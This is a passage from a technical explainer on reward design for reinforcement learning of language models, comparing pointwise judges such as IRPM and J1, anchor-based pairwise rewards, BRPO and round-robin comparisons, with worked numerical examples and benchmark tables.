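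Suppose the judge gives the chosen response 8, 7, 7 and 5, and the rejected response 7, 6, 5 and 4. The mean scores are 6.75 and 5.5. Without a margin, the rewards are:

| Response | Score | IRPM-Preference | IRPM-AUC | IRPM-Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 8 | 0.89 | 1.00 | +1 |
| Chosen | 7 | 0.77 | 0.75 | +1 |
| Chosen | 7 | 0.77 | 0.75 | +1 |
| Chosen | 5 | 0.40 | 0.25 | −1 |
| Rejected | 7 | 0.46 | 0.25 | −1 |
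| Rejected | 6 | 0.65 | 0.75 | +1 |
| Rejected | 5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | +1 |
| Rejected | 4 | 0.90 | 1.00 | +1 |

All three variants discourage the score of 5 for the chosen response and the 7 for the rejected one. IRPM-Mean rewards the 8 and the two 7s equally, while the other two variants favor the 8.

### Why rewarding the gap made training collapse

IRPM-Preference follows most directly from the theory, but it was the only variant that failed. Its scores spread further apart until training broke down. The other four improved on the untrained model, and IRPM-Mean did best by a small margin.

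Song and colleagues give two reasons. IRPM-Preference always gives a higher reward for a wider gap, even when the order is already right, and GRPO's normalization then amplifies these small differences in reward. Suppose the judge gives the chosen response 9, 8, 8 and 8, and gives the rejected response 2 every time. Under IRPM-Preference, the 9 gets a reward of 0.9991 and each 8 gets 0.9975. This difference is negligible, but after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the 9 has an advantage of 1.73 and each 8 has −0.58. Training therefore pushes the score up as strongly as if the 8s were mistakes. Under IRPM-Mean or IRPM-AUC, all four judgments get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the scores don't change.

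A scalar reward model uses the same logistic function without this problem. Part of the explanation is probably that it learns from the logarithm of the probability, whereas IRPM-Preference uses the probability itself. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A to B. The usual Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the model gives A a 70% chance of winning, which means a gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. A wider gap costs more on the 30% of labels that favor B than it gains on the rest. If the reward is the probability itself, the average reward for a gap $d$ is

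$$0.7\,\sigma(d) + 0.3\,(1-\sigma(d)) = 0.3 + 0.4\,\sigma(d)$$

This rises with $d$ however wide the gap already is, so there is no best gap at which training could settle.

The variants that work avoid the problem by discarding most of the information about gaps. Song and colleagues restore a little of it through the margin. Their training data comes from HelpSteer3-Preference, in which annotators marked how strongly they preferred one response. The margin is 0 for pairs labeled "better" and 1 point for pairs labeled "much better". Removing these margins lowered an 8-billion-parameter judge's average on two benchmarks from 74.0% to 72.9%. Most of that drop comes from JudgeBench, where the score fell by 1.7 points, or only six pairs, so the benefit is uncertain.

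Other changes had larger effects. The same judge fell to 71.6% when it wrote a score without a critique, and to 70.7% when its training data included pairs that annotators considered only slightly different. Sampling two scores per response instead of four also gave 71.6%, and sampling eight gave 73.7%.

### How good are IRPM's scores?

Song and colleagues trained judges of three sizes on about 21,000 pairs, starting from Qwen3 models. Training the largest took 656 GPU hours. They tested the judges on RM-Bench, JudgeBench, RewardBench, and PPE. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices subtle errors and ignores style. PPE combines PPE Correctness with human preferences from a chat site.

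| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench | PPE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 76.8 | 68.9 | 85.2 | 64.2 | 73.8 |
| IRPM-Mean-8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 85.7 | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| IRPM-Mean-14B | 80.3 | 72.4 | 86.3 | 67.7 | 76.7 |
| IRPM-Mean-32B | 79.6 | 74.6 | 87.3 | 67.2 | 77.2 |
| IRPM-Mean-32B, mean of 2 scores | 84.0 | 75.1 | 89.3 | 70.1 | 79.6 |
| IRPM-Mean-32B, mean of 8 scores | 84.8 | 77.7 | 91.2 | 71.5 | 81.3 |
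| J1-Qwen-32B-MultiTask, pairwise | 90.3 | 71.4 | 93.6 | 71.8 | 81.8 |

The 8-billion-parameter IRPM judge beat the untrained 32-billion-parameter model, but increasing the judge's size from 14 to 32 billion parameters added only half a point. For the largest judge, training added 3.4 points and averaging eight scores added another 4.1. The untrained model would presumably gain from averaging too, so the table doesn't show how much training adds when scores are averaged.

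IRPM appears to beat J1 on JudgeBench only because the two are scored differently. J1 gets credit for a pair only if its verdict is correct in both orders of the responses, while Song and colleagues give IRPM half credit for ties. The 32-billion-parameter IRPM judge tied on 9.0% of pairs, so without that credit its accuracy is 70.1%, slightly below J1's 71.4%.

IRPM seems better than an ordinary scalar reward model. Song and colleagues trained a scalar model from Qwen3-32B on the same dataset, and it reached 68.9% on JudgeBench, compared with 74.6% for IRPM, a difference of 20 pairs. A pairwise reasoning judge more than twice as large, trained on the same dataset, reached 75.1%.

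### Ties in written scores

J1's pointwise prompt allows 101 different scores, from 0.0 to 10.0. If a judge picked scores uniformly at random, two responses would tie about 1% of the time. On PPE Correctness, the tie rates were 10.5% to 13.7% for the J1 judges and 10.4% for IRPM-Mean-32B, mainly because judges use only part of the scale. Whitehouse and colleagues found that scores from 8 to 10 were the most common, whether J1-Qwen-32B-MultiTask scored responses alone or in pairs. The gaps between correct and incorrect responses were wider when it saw both, but uniformly wider gaps don't make pairwise scores better rewards, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group.

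Ties are likely to be more common in policy training than on these benchmarks, because the responses in a group all come from one model and are closer in quality. A few ties do little harm, but a group in which every response scores 8.5 provides no training signal.

The usual remedy is to score each response several times and average. Two responses might both get 8 on the first attempt, but over eight attempts one might average 7.9 and the other 8.2. This nearly eliminated exact ties for IRPM-Mean-32B:

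| Scores averaged per response | Average tie rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 8 | 0.47% |

Averaging the scores puts more pairs in the right order. The lower tie rate alone wouldn't show an improvement, since adding a random decimal to every score would also eliminate ties. Ties made up 7.5% of pairs, weighted in the same way as the accuracy average. Breaking all of them correctly would have added at most 3.7 points to accuracy, counting each tie as half correct. The actual gain was 4.1 points, so averaging must also have corrected some pairs that a single score put in the wrong order.

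Averaging 32 scores raised the strict accuracy of J1's 70-billion-parameter pointwise judge from 65.0% to 74.8%. Breaking the single-score judge's ties at random would have given 71.9%, so only about three of the ten points reflect better judgment. For comparison, a majority vote over 32 verdicts raised the pairwise judge's accuracy from 72.9% to 73.7%. The 74.8% figure calls for some caution, because the results for its five subsets average 77.8%. One of them, 81.9% on programming problems, is 21 points above the single-score result and may be a misprint.

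Averaging works because it reduces random variation in the scores. Suppose two responses truly differ by half a point, and each score varies around its true value with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are normally distributed, a single score for each response gives the right order about 64% of the time, and averaging eight scores for each gives it about 84% of the time. Like majority voting, averaging can't remove a consistent error.

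Averaging several scores per response also uses up much of the savings in judge calls. A group of eight responses needs eight calls with one score each, 16 with two and 64 with eight, while comparing every pair once takes 28. Scoring each response eight times takes fewer calls than comparing every pair only in groups of at least 18. Two or three scores are therefore a more sensible starting point for small groups, particularly since the second score gave IRPM more than half of the gain from averaging eight.

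### Related judges and policy training

PaTaRM (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) also trains a pointwise reasoning judge from preference pairs. Song and colleagues describe its aim as making training on pairs more like the later task of scoring single responses, whereas IRPM aims to save computation. At 14 billion parameters, PaTaRM, trained on 38,000 pairs, scored 76.2% on RM-Bench and 86.2% on RewardBench, while IRPM scored 80.3% and 86.3%. At 8 billion parameters, PaTaRM scored 74.5% and 84.2%, while IRPM scored 77.9% and 85.7%. The training data differed, so these results don't isolate the effect of the method.

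Another 2025 judge, TIR-Judge, can run code while it evaluates a response. With 8 billion parameters, it scored lower than IRPM on RM-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, but higher on PPE Correctness (70.3% to 68.7%), where being able to check an answer should help most.

All these results are for judging benchmarks. Whitehouse and colleagues did not train a policy with J1 in the original work. A follow-up, *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), used a 32-billion-parameter J1 judge to reward a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. The resulting policy did better on both mathematics and general instructions than policies trained with a scalar reward model or a rule-based answer checker.

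The follow-up also switched to training the judge on responses sampled from the policy itself and labeled by a stronger model or a verifier. Judges trained on other models' responses gave the policy much less useful rewards. The method worked only when the judge was considerably stronger than the policy. Both findings suggest that an off-the-shelf pointwise judge with good benchmark scores may not work on a new policy.

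Another experiment in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* shows that a model can agree with human labels more than 80% of the time and still make a policy worse when used as its reward. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on problems with complex mathematical answers, using a second model to check whether each answer matched a reference. One checker agreed with human labels on 82.7% of a set of difficult cases, but training with it lowered the policy's average score from 13.3% to 9.5%. Training with a stronger checker raised the score to 31.8%. Matching an answer to a reference is easier than judging open-ended writing, so this experiment doesn't establish how accurate a pointwise judge needs to be.

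Song and colleagues trained policies with IRPM too, and a later section compares the results and costs with those of a pairwise judge.

### What the scores mean

Training on pairs teaches the judge to put responses to the same prompt in the right order. It does not teach the judge to use the same scale for different prompts. Suppose the judge adds a constant $b(x)$ to every score for prompt $x$. The difference between two responses is then

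$$\big(s(x,y_c)+b(x)\big)-\big(s(x,y_r)+b(x)\big) = s(x,y_c)-s(x,y_r)$$

Adding the same constant to a judge's scores for every response to a prompt doesn't change its training reward, because the constant cancels. This holds for Pointwise-J1 and for every version of IRPM, as long as the scores stay within the allowed range. A judge could give good condolence letters a 9 and equally good proofs a 6 without losing any reward. This wouldn't show up in the benchmarks either, because they compare responses to the same prompt.

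Song and colleagues say that IRPM's scores are comparable across candidate sets. When they explain why the method works, they claim only that the scores should be consistent for ranking responses to a fixed prompt. The scores are comparable in that sense, because a pointwise judge doesn't see the other candidates, so a response's expected score stays the same when they change. This is true of any pointwise judge, and it doesn't make scores comparable across prompts.

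The instructions do provide some common scale. IRPM's prompt reserves 8 to 10 for excellent responses and describes the faults that belong to each lower range. But training rewards the judge only for ordering each pair correctly, not for following these descriptions. One way to test the scale is to have the judge score answers to several kinds of problem with known solutions, without showing it the solutions. If 80% of the answers that get a 7 are correct for one kind of problem and only 40% for another, the scores aren't comparable across the two.

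Standard GRPO doesn't need scores to be comparable across prompts, because it subtracts the mean of each prompt's group. They do need to be comparable if the code keeps only responses that score at least 7, or normalizes rewards over a batch of different prompts.

The gaps between scores within a group are a more immediate concern. In the first section, changing the scores from 8, 7, 7 and 3 to 8, 4, 4 and 3 reversed the effect of training on the two middle responses. Both sets rank the responses in the same order, so Pointwise-J1 would receive the same reward for either. IRPM-Mean's margins limit the gaps only by requiring a lead of more than one point when annotators consider a response much better.

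Training a scalar reward model ties the gap between two scores to the share of annotators who prefer one response. Pointwise-J1's training rewards only the correct order, so for a pair on which 70% of annotators prefer A, the judge earns the most on average by always scoring A higher, whether by 0.1 or by 5 points. The size of the gap comes mainly from how the original model used a ten-point scale and any side effects of training on that use. High accuracy on pairs is therefore no evidence that the gaps are the right size, though they may be reasonable, and a judge that can work through a proof may still give better rewards than a scalar model that can't.

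## Comparing each response with reference answers

A pairwise judge can give each response its own reward if it compares all of them with the same reference answer, or anchor. The developer chooses one or more anchors for each prompt, the judge compares every sampled response with every anchor, and each response's reward is its win rate:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[y_i \succ a_k]$$

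The term in the sum is 1 if the judge prefers response $y_i$ to anchor $a_k$, and 0 otherwise. Comparing a group of $m$ responses with $n$ anchors takes $mn$ judge calls.

### One anchor or several

Suppose A, B and C beat the only anchor and D loses to it. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. A, B and C each get an advantage of 0.58, and D gets −1.73. Training pushes the policy away from D but reinforces A, B and C equally. If D also beats the anchor, all four rewards are 1 and every advantage is zero, so the four judge calls provide no training signal.

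With a single anchor, the advantages depend only on the share $w$ of the group that wins:

$$A_{\text{win}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-w}{w}}, \qquad A_{\text{loss}} = -\sqrt{\frac{w}{1-w}}$$

In a group of eight with seven wins, the losing response gets −2.65 and the winners get 0.38 each. If the judge was wrong about the losing response, that mistake has the largest effect in the group.

A group provides no signal when all eight verdicts agree, which becomes common once the policy is clearly better than the anchor. If each response wins with probability $p$, independently of the others, this happens with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$. That is less than 1% when $p$ is 0.5, but 43% when it is 0.9 and 66% when it is 0.95.

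More anchors allow finer distinctions. A response can beat anywhere from 0 to $n$ of them, so $n$ anchors give at most $n+1$ different rewards. Here are the same four responses with three anchors of different quality:

| Response | Weak anchor | Medium anchor | Strong anchor | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Win | Win | Win | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| B | Win | Win | Loss | 0.67 | 0.23 |
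| C | Win | Win | Loss | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| D | Loss | Loss | Loss | 0.00 | −1.61 |

The strong anchor separates A from B and C. The other two anchors both separate D from the rest, so the second widens that gap but adds no new level. *RRC* argues that such gaps approximate true differences in quality, because a much better response beats more anchors. This is only true if the anchors are spread evenly. The gap between two rewards is the share of anchors that one response beats and the other doesn't, so adding five anchors between A and B in quality would widen their gap even though the responses hadn't changed.

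Wang and colleagues also varied the number of anchors, using 3-billion-parameter judges and groups of 8 and 16 responses. More anchors gave better policies, with diminishing returns. Eight or 16 anchors were enough for substantial gains, but performance leveled off or fell slightly with 256. The researchers suspect that so many answers from one model become redundant.

Anchors save judge calls only when there are few of them. Comparing every pair of $m$ responses once takes $m(m-1)/2$ calls, while comparing each response with $n$ anchors takes $mn$, so anchors take fewer calls if $n$ is below $(m-1)/2$. For a group of eight, that means three anchors at most. The main experiments in *RRC* used eight anchors for groups of eight, which takes 64 calls per prompt, whereas comparing every pair would take 28.

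### Hard, graded and probabilistic verdicts

The formula above uses hard verdicts, in which the response either wins or loses. *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2026), a method for training models to write long texts, also allows ties, which receive a reward of 0.5.

A graded verdict also shows how clear the win is. Reflection trained Beam with five-level verdicts, from strongly disfavored (0) to strongly favored (1), so one anchor can produce five different rewards. Suppose the levels are evenly spaced, and the judge strongly favors A, favors B and C, and disfavors D. The rewards are then 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25. The advantages are the same as in the table above, but they take four judge calls instead of twelve.

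These extra levels help only if the judge applies them consistently, and training on correct verdicts alone doesn't teach it to do that. Reflection calibrated its judge against human ratings and collected new ratings every two weeks on responses from the latest versions of the model.

The third option is to use the probability that the judge assigns to its verdict, which can take any value between 0 and 1. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, trained a judge to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. It compares each response with the anchor in both orders, and the reward is the average probability of preferring the response:

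$$r = \frac{P(\text{first is better} \mid y, a) + P(\text{second is better} \mid a, y)}{2}$$

The baseline in *RRC* uses the same kind of probability, from a judge that reasons before giving its verdict and compares each response with the anchor in only one order.

Reasoning makes this probability much less informative. Suppose a judge is unsure about a pair and would prefer the response in 70% of its judgments. If it hasn't written any reasoning, it can give the verdict "A" a probability of 0.7. If it reasons first, it may end a paragraph with the conclusion that A is clearer and more complete, and after such a paragraph the probability of "A" is close to 1. In the other 30% of judgments the reasoning favors B, and the probability of "A" is close to 0. In symbols, with $z$ standing for the written reasoning,

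$$P(A) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(A \mid z)$$

Almost all of the judge's uncertainty comes from $P(z)$, the variation in its reasoning between judgments, while a single judgment gives only $P(A \mid z)$.

Wang and colleagues measured this effect in *RRC* with a pointwise judge that reasons and then labels a single response. The probability of a positive label was below 0.1 in 42.3% of cases and above 0.9 in 46.0%. The explanation also applies to pairwise judges. Reflection tried probabilities from its own pairwise judge and found that they saturated during training, so responses got nearly the maximum reward for marginal differences or none at all.

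A saturated probability can be worse than a hard verdict. Suppose all four responses beat the anchor, with probabilities of 0.999, 0.998, 0.998 and 0.994. Hard verdicts would give each response an advantage of zero. If the probabilities are used as rewards, GRPO magnifies their tiny differences, as it did for IRPM-Preference, and the advantages are 0.91, 0.39, 0.39 and −1.69, the same as for the pointwise scores of 8, 7, 7 and 3 in the first section.

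Averaging the probability over many judgments would recover the 70%, but it would then have little advantage over counting verdicts. When Wang and colleagues tried averaging, the trained policies were slightly worse than with a majority vote.

A judge that doesn't reason can have usable probabilities, particularly if its training discourages extreme ones. *GRAM* uses label smoothing, which treats each label as only 90% certain. The loss for one example in which A is the better response is

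$$L = -\big[0.9\,\ln P(A) + 0.1\,\ln P(B)\big]$$

It is lowest at $P(A) = 0.9$, so the judge gains nothing from higher confidence. The drawback is losing the written reasoning that makes these judges more accurate on difficult questions.

### From win probabilities to a scalar reward

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win probability contains the same information as the output of a scalar reward model. Let response $i$ have strength $s_i$ and the anchor strength $s_a$, and let $p_i$ be the response's chance of winning under the formula in the first section. Dividing $p_i$ by the chance of losing gives the odds, $p_i/(1-p_i) = e^{s_i-s_a}$. Taking logarithms gives

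$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = s_i - s_a$$

The left side is the log-odds. Every response in the group has the same anchor, so $s_a$ is a constant, and subtracting the group mean in GRPO cancels it. Using log-odds as rewards therefore gives the same advantages as using the strengths, whichever anchor the developer picks.

Using the win probability as the reward doesn't have this property, because the probability flattens out as the response pulls ahead of the anchor. Take two responses whose strengths differ by 1. If the weaker one is level with the anchor, they win 50% and 73% of the time. If it is 4 ahead, they win 98.2% and 99.3% of the time. The advantages then depend on the anchor. Suppose the strengths of A, B, C and D are 8, 7, 7 and 3:

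| Reward | A | B and C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, any anchor | 0.91 | 0.39 | −1.69 |
| Win probability, anchor with strength 7 | 1.13 | 0.24 | −1.61 |
| Win probability, anchor with strength 3 | 0.61 | 0.56 | −1.73 |

Against the weaker anchor, A's lead over B and C almost disappears, even though the judge's preferences are the same.

In practice, the loss is greater because the judge gives only verdicts, and the developer has to estimate the probabilities from them. About 33 comparisons per response are needed to make the gap between 50% and 73% twice its standard error, and about 760 are needed for the gap between 98.2% and 99.3%. When a policy is far ahead of its anchor, the comparisons therefore provide almost no information about which of its responses are best.

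Converting win rates to log-odds restores the right scale on average, but it doesn't solve this problem because it also magnifies the noise, and a response that wins all its comparisons has infinite log-odds. Adding half a win and half a loss to each record keeps the log-odds finite. Five wins out of five then count as 5.5 to 0.5, which gives log-odds of 2.4. The better remedy is to use an anchor about as strong as the policy, because each verdict is then most informative.

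For a judge that doesn't reason, a single call gives the log-odds, which equal the difference between the scores the model computes for "A" and "B" just before converting them to probabilities. *GRAM* shows that its training loss is the Bradley–Terry loss applied to this difference, plus a penalty on large differences. With a reasoning judge, the same difference mostly measures how firmly the last sentence of the reasoning stated the conclusion.

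### A random response from the group

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), which picks a random response from each sampled group as the anchor. A response that beats the anchor gets an advantage of +1, and any other gets −1. BRPO doesn't subtract the group mean or divide by the standard deviation, because the expected advantage is supposed to be zero already. Any two responses from the same policy are equally likely to serve as the anchor, so wins and losses should balance in the long run.

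They needn't balance in any one group. Take the six verdicts from the first section, in which A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D:

| Anchor | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| B | +1 | – | −1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | +1 | – | −1 |
| D | +1 | +1 | +1 | – |
| Average | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.33 | −1 |

The averages match the win rates from comparing every pair, which are two out of three for A, B and C, and zero for D. BRPO therefore gives a noisy estimate of the round-robin result with $m-1$ judge calls instead of $m(m-1)/2$. The estimate can be badly off in a single step. For example, when A is the anchor, training discourages B as strongly as D.

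The exact scoring rules matter more than in standard GRPO, because nothing corrects the average advantage if it isn't zero. The published formula gives −1 to ties. Applied literally, it also gives −1 to the anchor, which can't beat itself. When *GRAM* ranks a list of responses against a randomly chosen one, it gives the chosen response the neutral value of 0.5 on its scale from 0 to 1, which would correspond to 0 in BRPO. If the judge votes several times, a response must win every vote to get +1. A response evenly matched with the anchor wins both of two independent votes only a quarter of the time, so its expected advantage is −0.5.

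Jia and colleagues discard a prompt if the anchor is so good or bad that nearly all verdicts agree. With groups of 16, they drop it when at least 13 of the 16 advantages have the same sign. This rule may discard many prompts. If the judge were perfectly consistent, the anchor's rank would determine the split, and 7 of the 16 possible anchors would lead to a discarded prompt. A noisier judge would lead to fewer discarded prompts.

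Policies trained with BRPO scored higher than those trained with a scalar reward model, even though BRPO's judge was less accurate (57.5% against 64.7% on a creative writing test). Starting from an untuned model, the BRPO policy scored 3.84 on the team's own writing test, while the scalar-trained policy scored 2.83 and sometimes degenerated into gibberish. Starting from a fine-tuned model, the scores were 3.93 and 3.69. Human raters preferred the BRPO policy on 28 of 166 prompts and the scalar-trained policy on 18, with no preference on 120, but this difference is too small to be conclusive. These comparisons change both the judge and the method of converting judgments into rewards, so they don't show whether a random anchor is better than a fixed one.

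### Other choices of anchor

The baseline in *RRC* uses the current policy's greedy answer, produced by choosing the most probable next word at every step. Like BRPO's anchor, this answer improves with the policy, but it doesn't vary at random. It requires generating one more response per prompt.

For their own method, Wang and colleagues sample the anchors from a reference policy that doesn't change during training, so the developer can generate them all in advance.

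*Tournament Style RL*, from the 2026 ICML conference, instead uses a small, fixed set of answers chosen to vary in quality. The developer ranks them before training to check that they cover a wide range, and the judge then compares each new response with all of them. The reward is the share of these comparisons the response wins, so it doesn't depend on the ranking. On four subjective tasks and with two models, this method gave better results than existing ones, and people who compared the outputs blindly also preferred those from this method. Such a set has an advantage over samples from a single model, because at every stage of training at least one answer is likely to be close to the policy's level.

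*RankBuffer* (2026) has the judge place a response among all the anchors in a single call, with the anchors ordered from worst to best. Four anchors give five possible places, so one call distinguishes as many levels as four separate comparisons. If several responses land in the same place, the judge ranks them in a further call. This method needs a judge that can handle many answers in one prompt, which a judge trained only on pairs may not do well.

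For Beam, Reflection used one anchor per prompt. To choose it, Reflection generated candidates with several models and kept the first, in a fixed order of priority, that passed checks for factual errors and outdated information. It dropped the 2.6% of prompts for which no candidate passed. Zhang and colleagues use an anchor only to seed a knockout tournament, which a later section describes.

### Should the anchors change during training?

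Wang and colleagues argue in *RRC* that anchors should not come from the current policy, because the target then moves. As the policy improves, so do its anchors, and the reward for a given response can fall although the response hasn't changed. They write the gradient of the expected reward, meaning the direction in which to change the policy's weights, as a sum of two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta r\big]$$

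The first term makes better responses more likely. The second comes from the effect of the weights on the anchors, so it is zero unless the anchors come from the current policy, which in their view makes training less stable.

The algebra is right, but it matters less than it seems to because GRPO treats the rewards as given numbers and follows only the first term. Training on the policy's own answers works only because GRPO leaves out the second term. Two responses from the same policy beat each other equally often, so the expected reward is always 0.5 and the two terms cancel exactly. Following the first term alone makes the policy better than its current version, which is how game-playing programs learn by playing against themselves. GRPO also compares rewards only within a group, so changing the anchors between steps doesn't make the comparisons unfair as long as all the responses in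 a group have the same anchors.

Still, fixed anchors have two advantages. If the judge's preferences contain cycles, a policy could keep beating its latest version and yet end up back where it started. A fixed anchor prevents this because the expected reward for a given response never changes. The average win rate against a fixed anchor also shows progress, since it rises as the policy improves, whereas the win rate against the policy's own answers stays near 50%.

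None of the experiments in *RRC* compares the same number of anchors from a fixed policy and from the current one, so they don't show which source is better. Fixed anchors did slightly better than a round robin in most tests, but the two methods differ in other ways too.

The opposite risk is that the policy improves beyond its anchors, and there is more direct evidence for this. When Reflection used anchors that were too easy, rewards were saturated from the start. With anchors from mid-sized models, they were saturated by the end of training. Jia and colleagues considered using the best response from an earlier round as the anchor, but rejected the idea because that response would soon be out of date.

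Lei and colleagues tested fixed anchors of different quality with a 7-billion-parameter policy. These are its scores on WritingBench, a writing benchmark:

| Anchors | Score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.7 |
| The policy's own answers | 86.8 |
| Answers from Qwen-Plus | 87.0 |
| Answers from DeepSeek-R1 | 86.2 |
| The best available answer to each prompt | 82.5 |

They conclude that anchors can be too weak or too strong, but their results show a serious loss only when anchors are too strong. Using the policy's own answers as anchors gave a score only 0.2 points below the best choice, which is within the variation between evaluation runs. Training against the best available answers left the policy worse than before training, presumably because it almost never won a comparison. These runs used proximal policy optimization, so the figures may differ for GRPO, though GRPO also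 gets no signal from a group that loses every comparison.

One solution is to raise the standard gradually. Each prompt has its own sequence of reference answers, starting with one from the initial policy and continuing with answers from stronger models. When the policy beats the current reference answer, the next one replaces it. This method averaged 84.5 over three benchmarks, compared with 83.4 for mixed training without a schedule and 83.8 for a preset schedule. The standard deviations were 0.2 to 0.5, so the advantage over a preset schedule is uncertain. Advancing after a single win also makes the method sensitive to mistakes by the judge.

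*RankBuffer* updates its ladder with the policy's own responses. A response that ranks above the top anchor becomes the new top anchor. When many responses fall between the same two anchors, one of them becomes a new anchor there. The method also removes anchors that no longer separate responses. Over four passes through 1,000 prompts, the average ladder grew from 4 anchors to about 7.5. Many of the new anchors were added at the top because the policy had produced responses that ranked above the original ones.

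It is less clear whether updating the anchors helped. The average score over four benchmarks was higher with updates (57.3 versus 55.0) when the initial anchors came from a public dataset, but lower (55.3 versus 56.5) when they came from the policy itself. Differences of one or two points between single training runs could easily be noise, and 200 training steps is a fairly short run.

A developer can also keep a fixed reference answer and add a second reward. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) combines a comparison against a frozen model's response with a ranking of the responses within the group. The ranking still distinguishes between the responses when they all beat the frozen model's.

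On this evidence, it is best to start with anchors that the policy beats about half the time and replace them when it beats them almost every time. In a short run, the anchors may never need replacing.

### What happens to cycles

Anchor rewards are numbers, so they always put responses in a consistent order, possibly with ties, even when the judge's preferences are inconsistent. The judge never compares two responses with each other, so any cycle in its preferences among them goes undetected, and the choice of anchor determines which response ranks higher.

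Suppose again that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Let the anchor resemble one of the three so closely that the judge treats it in the same way:

| Anchor resembles | Wins | Loses | Direct verdict on those two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | B | B beats C |
| B | A | C | C beats A |
| C | B | A | A beats B |

With each of these anchors, training favors a response that would lose a direct comparison with the one it discourages. Repeating the comparisons doesn't reveal the problem, because the judge's verdicts against the anchor don't change. A policy trained against the same anchor for a long time may learn whatever beats that answer. Jia and colleagues raise a similar concern about superficial patterns in an anchor. When all three anchors are used, each of A, B and C clearly beats one anchor, clearly loses to another and has an even chance against the one it resembles, so none of them comes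 out ahead on average.

Using two or more anchors can reveal some inconsistencies without extra judge calls. If every verdict followed a single ranking, the stronger of two responses would beat every anchor that the weaker one beats. The verdicts therefore contradict each other if response A beats only the first anchor and response B beats only the second. A judge that chose winners at random would produce such a contradiction for 1 in 8 combinations of two responses and two anchors. A rate close to that means the verdicts are mostly noise or the judge is applying conflicting criteria.

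This check doesn't detect a cycle among the responses. To find one, the developer has to sample some groups, have the judge compare the responses in each group directly, and count how often its verdicts contradict the order of their rewards.

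## Comparing all responses in a group with one another

A round robin needs no anchors, because the responses in a group serve as one another's opponents. The judge compares every response with every other, and each response's reward is its win rate:

$$r_i = \frac{w_i}{m-1}$$

Here $w_i$ is the number of comparisons that response $i$ wins. The code randomizes or balances the order of the two responses in each pair. Every verdict counts as a win for one response and a loss for the other, so the 28 calls for a group of eight give each response seven results. Comparing responses with anchors instead would take 56 calls to give each response seven results.

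In the four-response example, A, B and C beat one another in a cycle and all beat D, so they win two comparisons each and D wins none. The win rates are 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29. A, B and C therefore tie with an advantage of 0.58 each, and D gets −1.73.

If the judge had preferred A to C, there would be no cycle, and A, B, C and D would have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, with advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Changing that one verdict would make training discourage C instead of reinforcing it. It would also weaken the push away from D, which loses every comparison either way.

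### A fixed mean and a nearly fixed spread

Each comparison produces exactly one win, so the group's wins always add up to $m(m-1)/2$ and the mean win rate is always one half. A group of eight excellent condolence letters gets the same average reward as a group of eight terrible ones. GRPO subtracts the mean anyway, but a developer can't use win rates to drop prompts on which every response is poor or to see whether the policy is improving.

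The spread is a more serious limitation. If $T$ is the number of cyclic triples in the group, the earlier formula for counting them also gives the variance of the win counts:

$$\text{Var}(w) = \frac{m^2-1}{12} - \frac{2T}{m}$$

The quality of the responses appears nowhere in this formula. The spread of win rates shows how consistent the judge was, but not how far apart the responses are. Without cycles, eight responses always have these advantages:

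| Wins | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 1.53 | 1.09 | 0.65 | 0.22 | −0.22 | −0.65 | −1.09 | −1.53 |

A strict ranking puts equal steps between responses, however much they differ in quality. The eight responses would be spaced the same way whether they differed by a single comma or one was excellent and the rest were nonsense. With pointwise scores, one terrible response would still score far below the others.

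This limit also has an advantage, because a response with a greatly inflated score can't dominate its group. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a method for training image generators, reduced reward hacking by converting a reward model's scores into win rates, without changing the reward model.

### When the judge is guessing

Suppose all eight responses are equally good and the judge picks the winner of each comparison at random. A typical result is 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 2 wins. The advantages are then 1.13 for the top three responses, 0.38 and −0.38 for the middle two, and −1.13 for the bottom three. Random verdicts produce advantages as large as informative ones do, because dividing by the standard deviation makes the average squared advantage equal to 1 in any group with unequal rewards.

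Unless the judge can declare ties, eight responses can't all win the same number of comparisons. Each would need to win 3.5, and no response can win half a comparison. Training therefore changes the policy even when there is nothing to learn from the group.

Random advantages cancel out over many groups, so they slow training without biasing it. A judge that always picks the longer of two equally good responses does more harm, because it ranks them strictly by length in every group, with advantages of up to 1.53.

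When the responses are equally good, a round robin amplifies noise much as pointwise scores do, so it helps only if the judge can detect differences that pointwise scores miss. Skipping the division by the standard deviation reduces the problem. Random verdicts then produce advantages about 58% as large as those from a strict ranking in a group of eight, and about 42% as large in a group of sixteen. *ArenaRL* can't benefit from this, because Zhang and colleagues sort the responses by win rate and assign evenly spaced rewards from 1 to 0.

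The round robin isn't always the best choice, even though it has been called the "gold standard" against which to measure schedules with fewer comparisons. In *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), a policy trained by comparing every pair scored 6 points lower than one trained with a tournament that used fewer comparisons.

### Where the gaps come from

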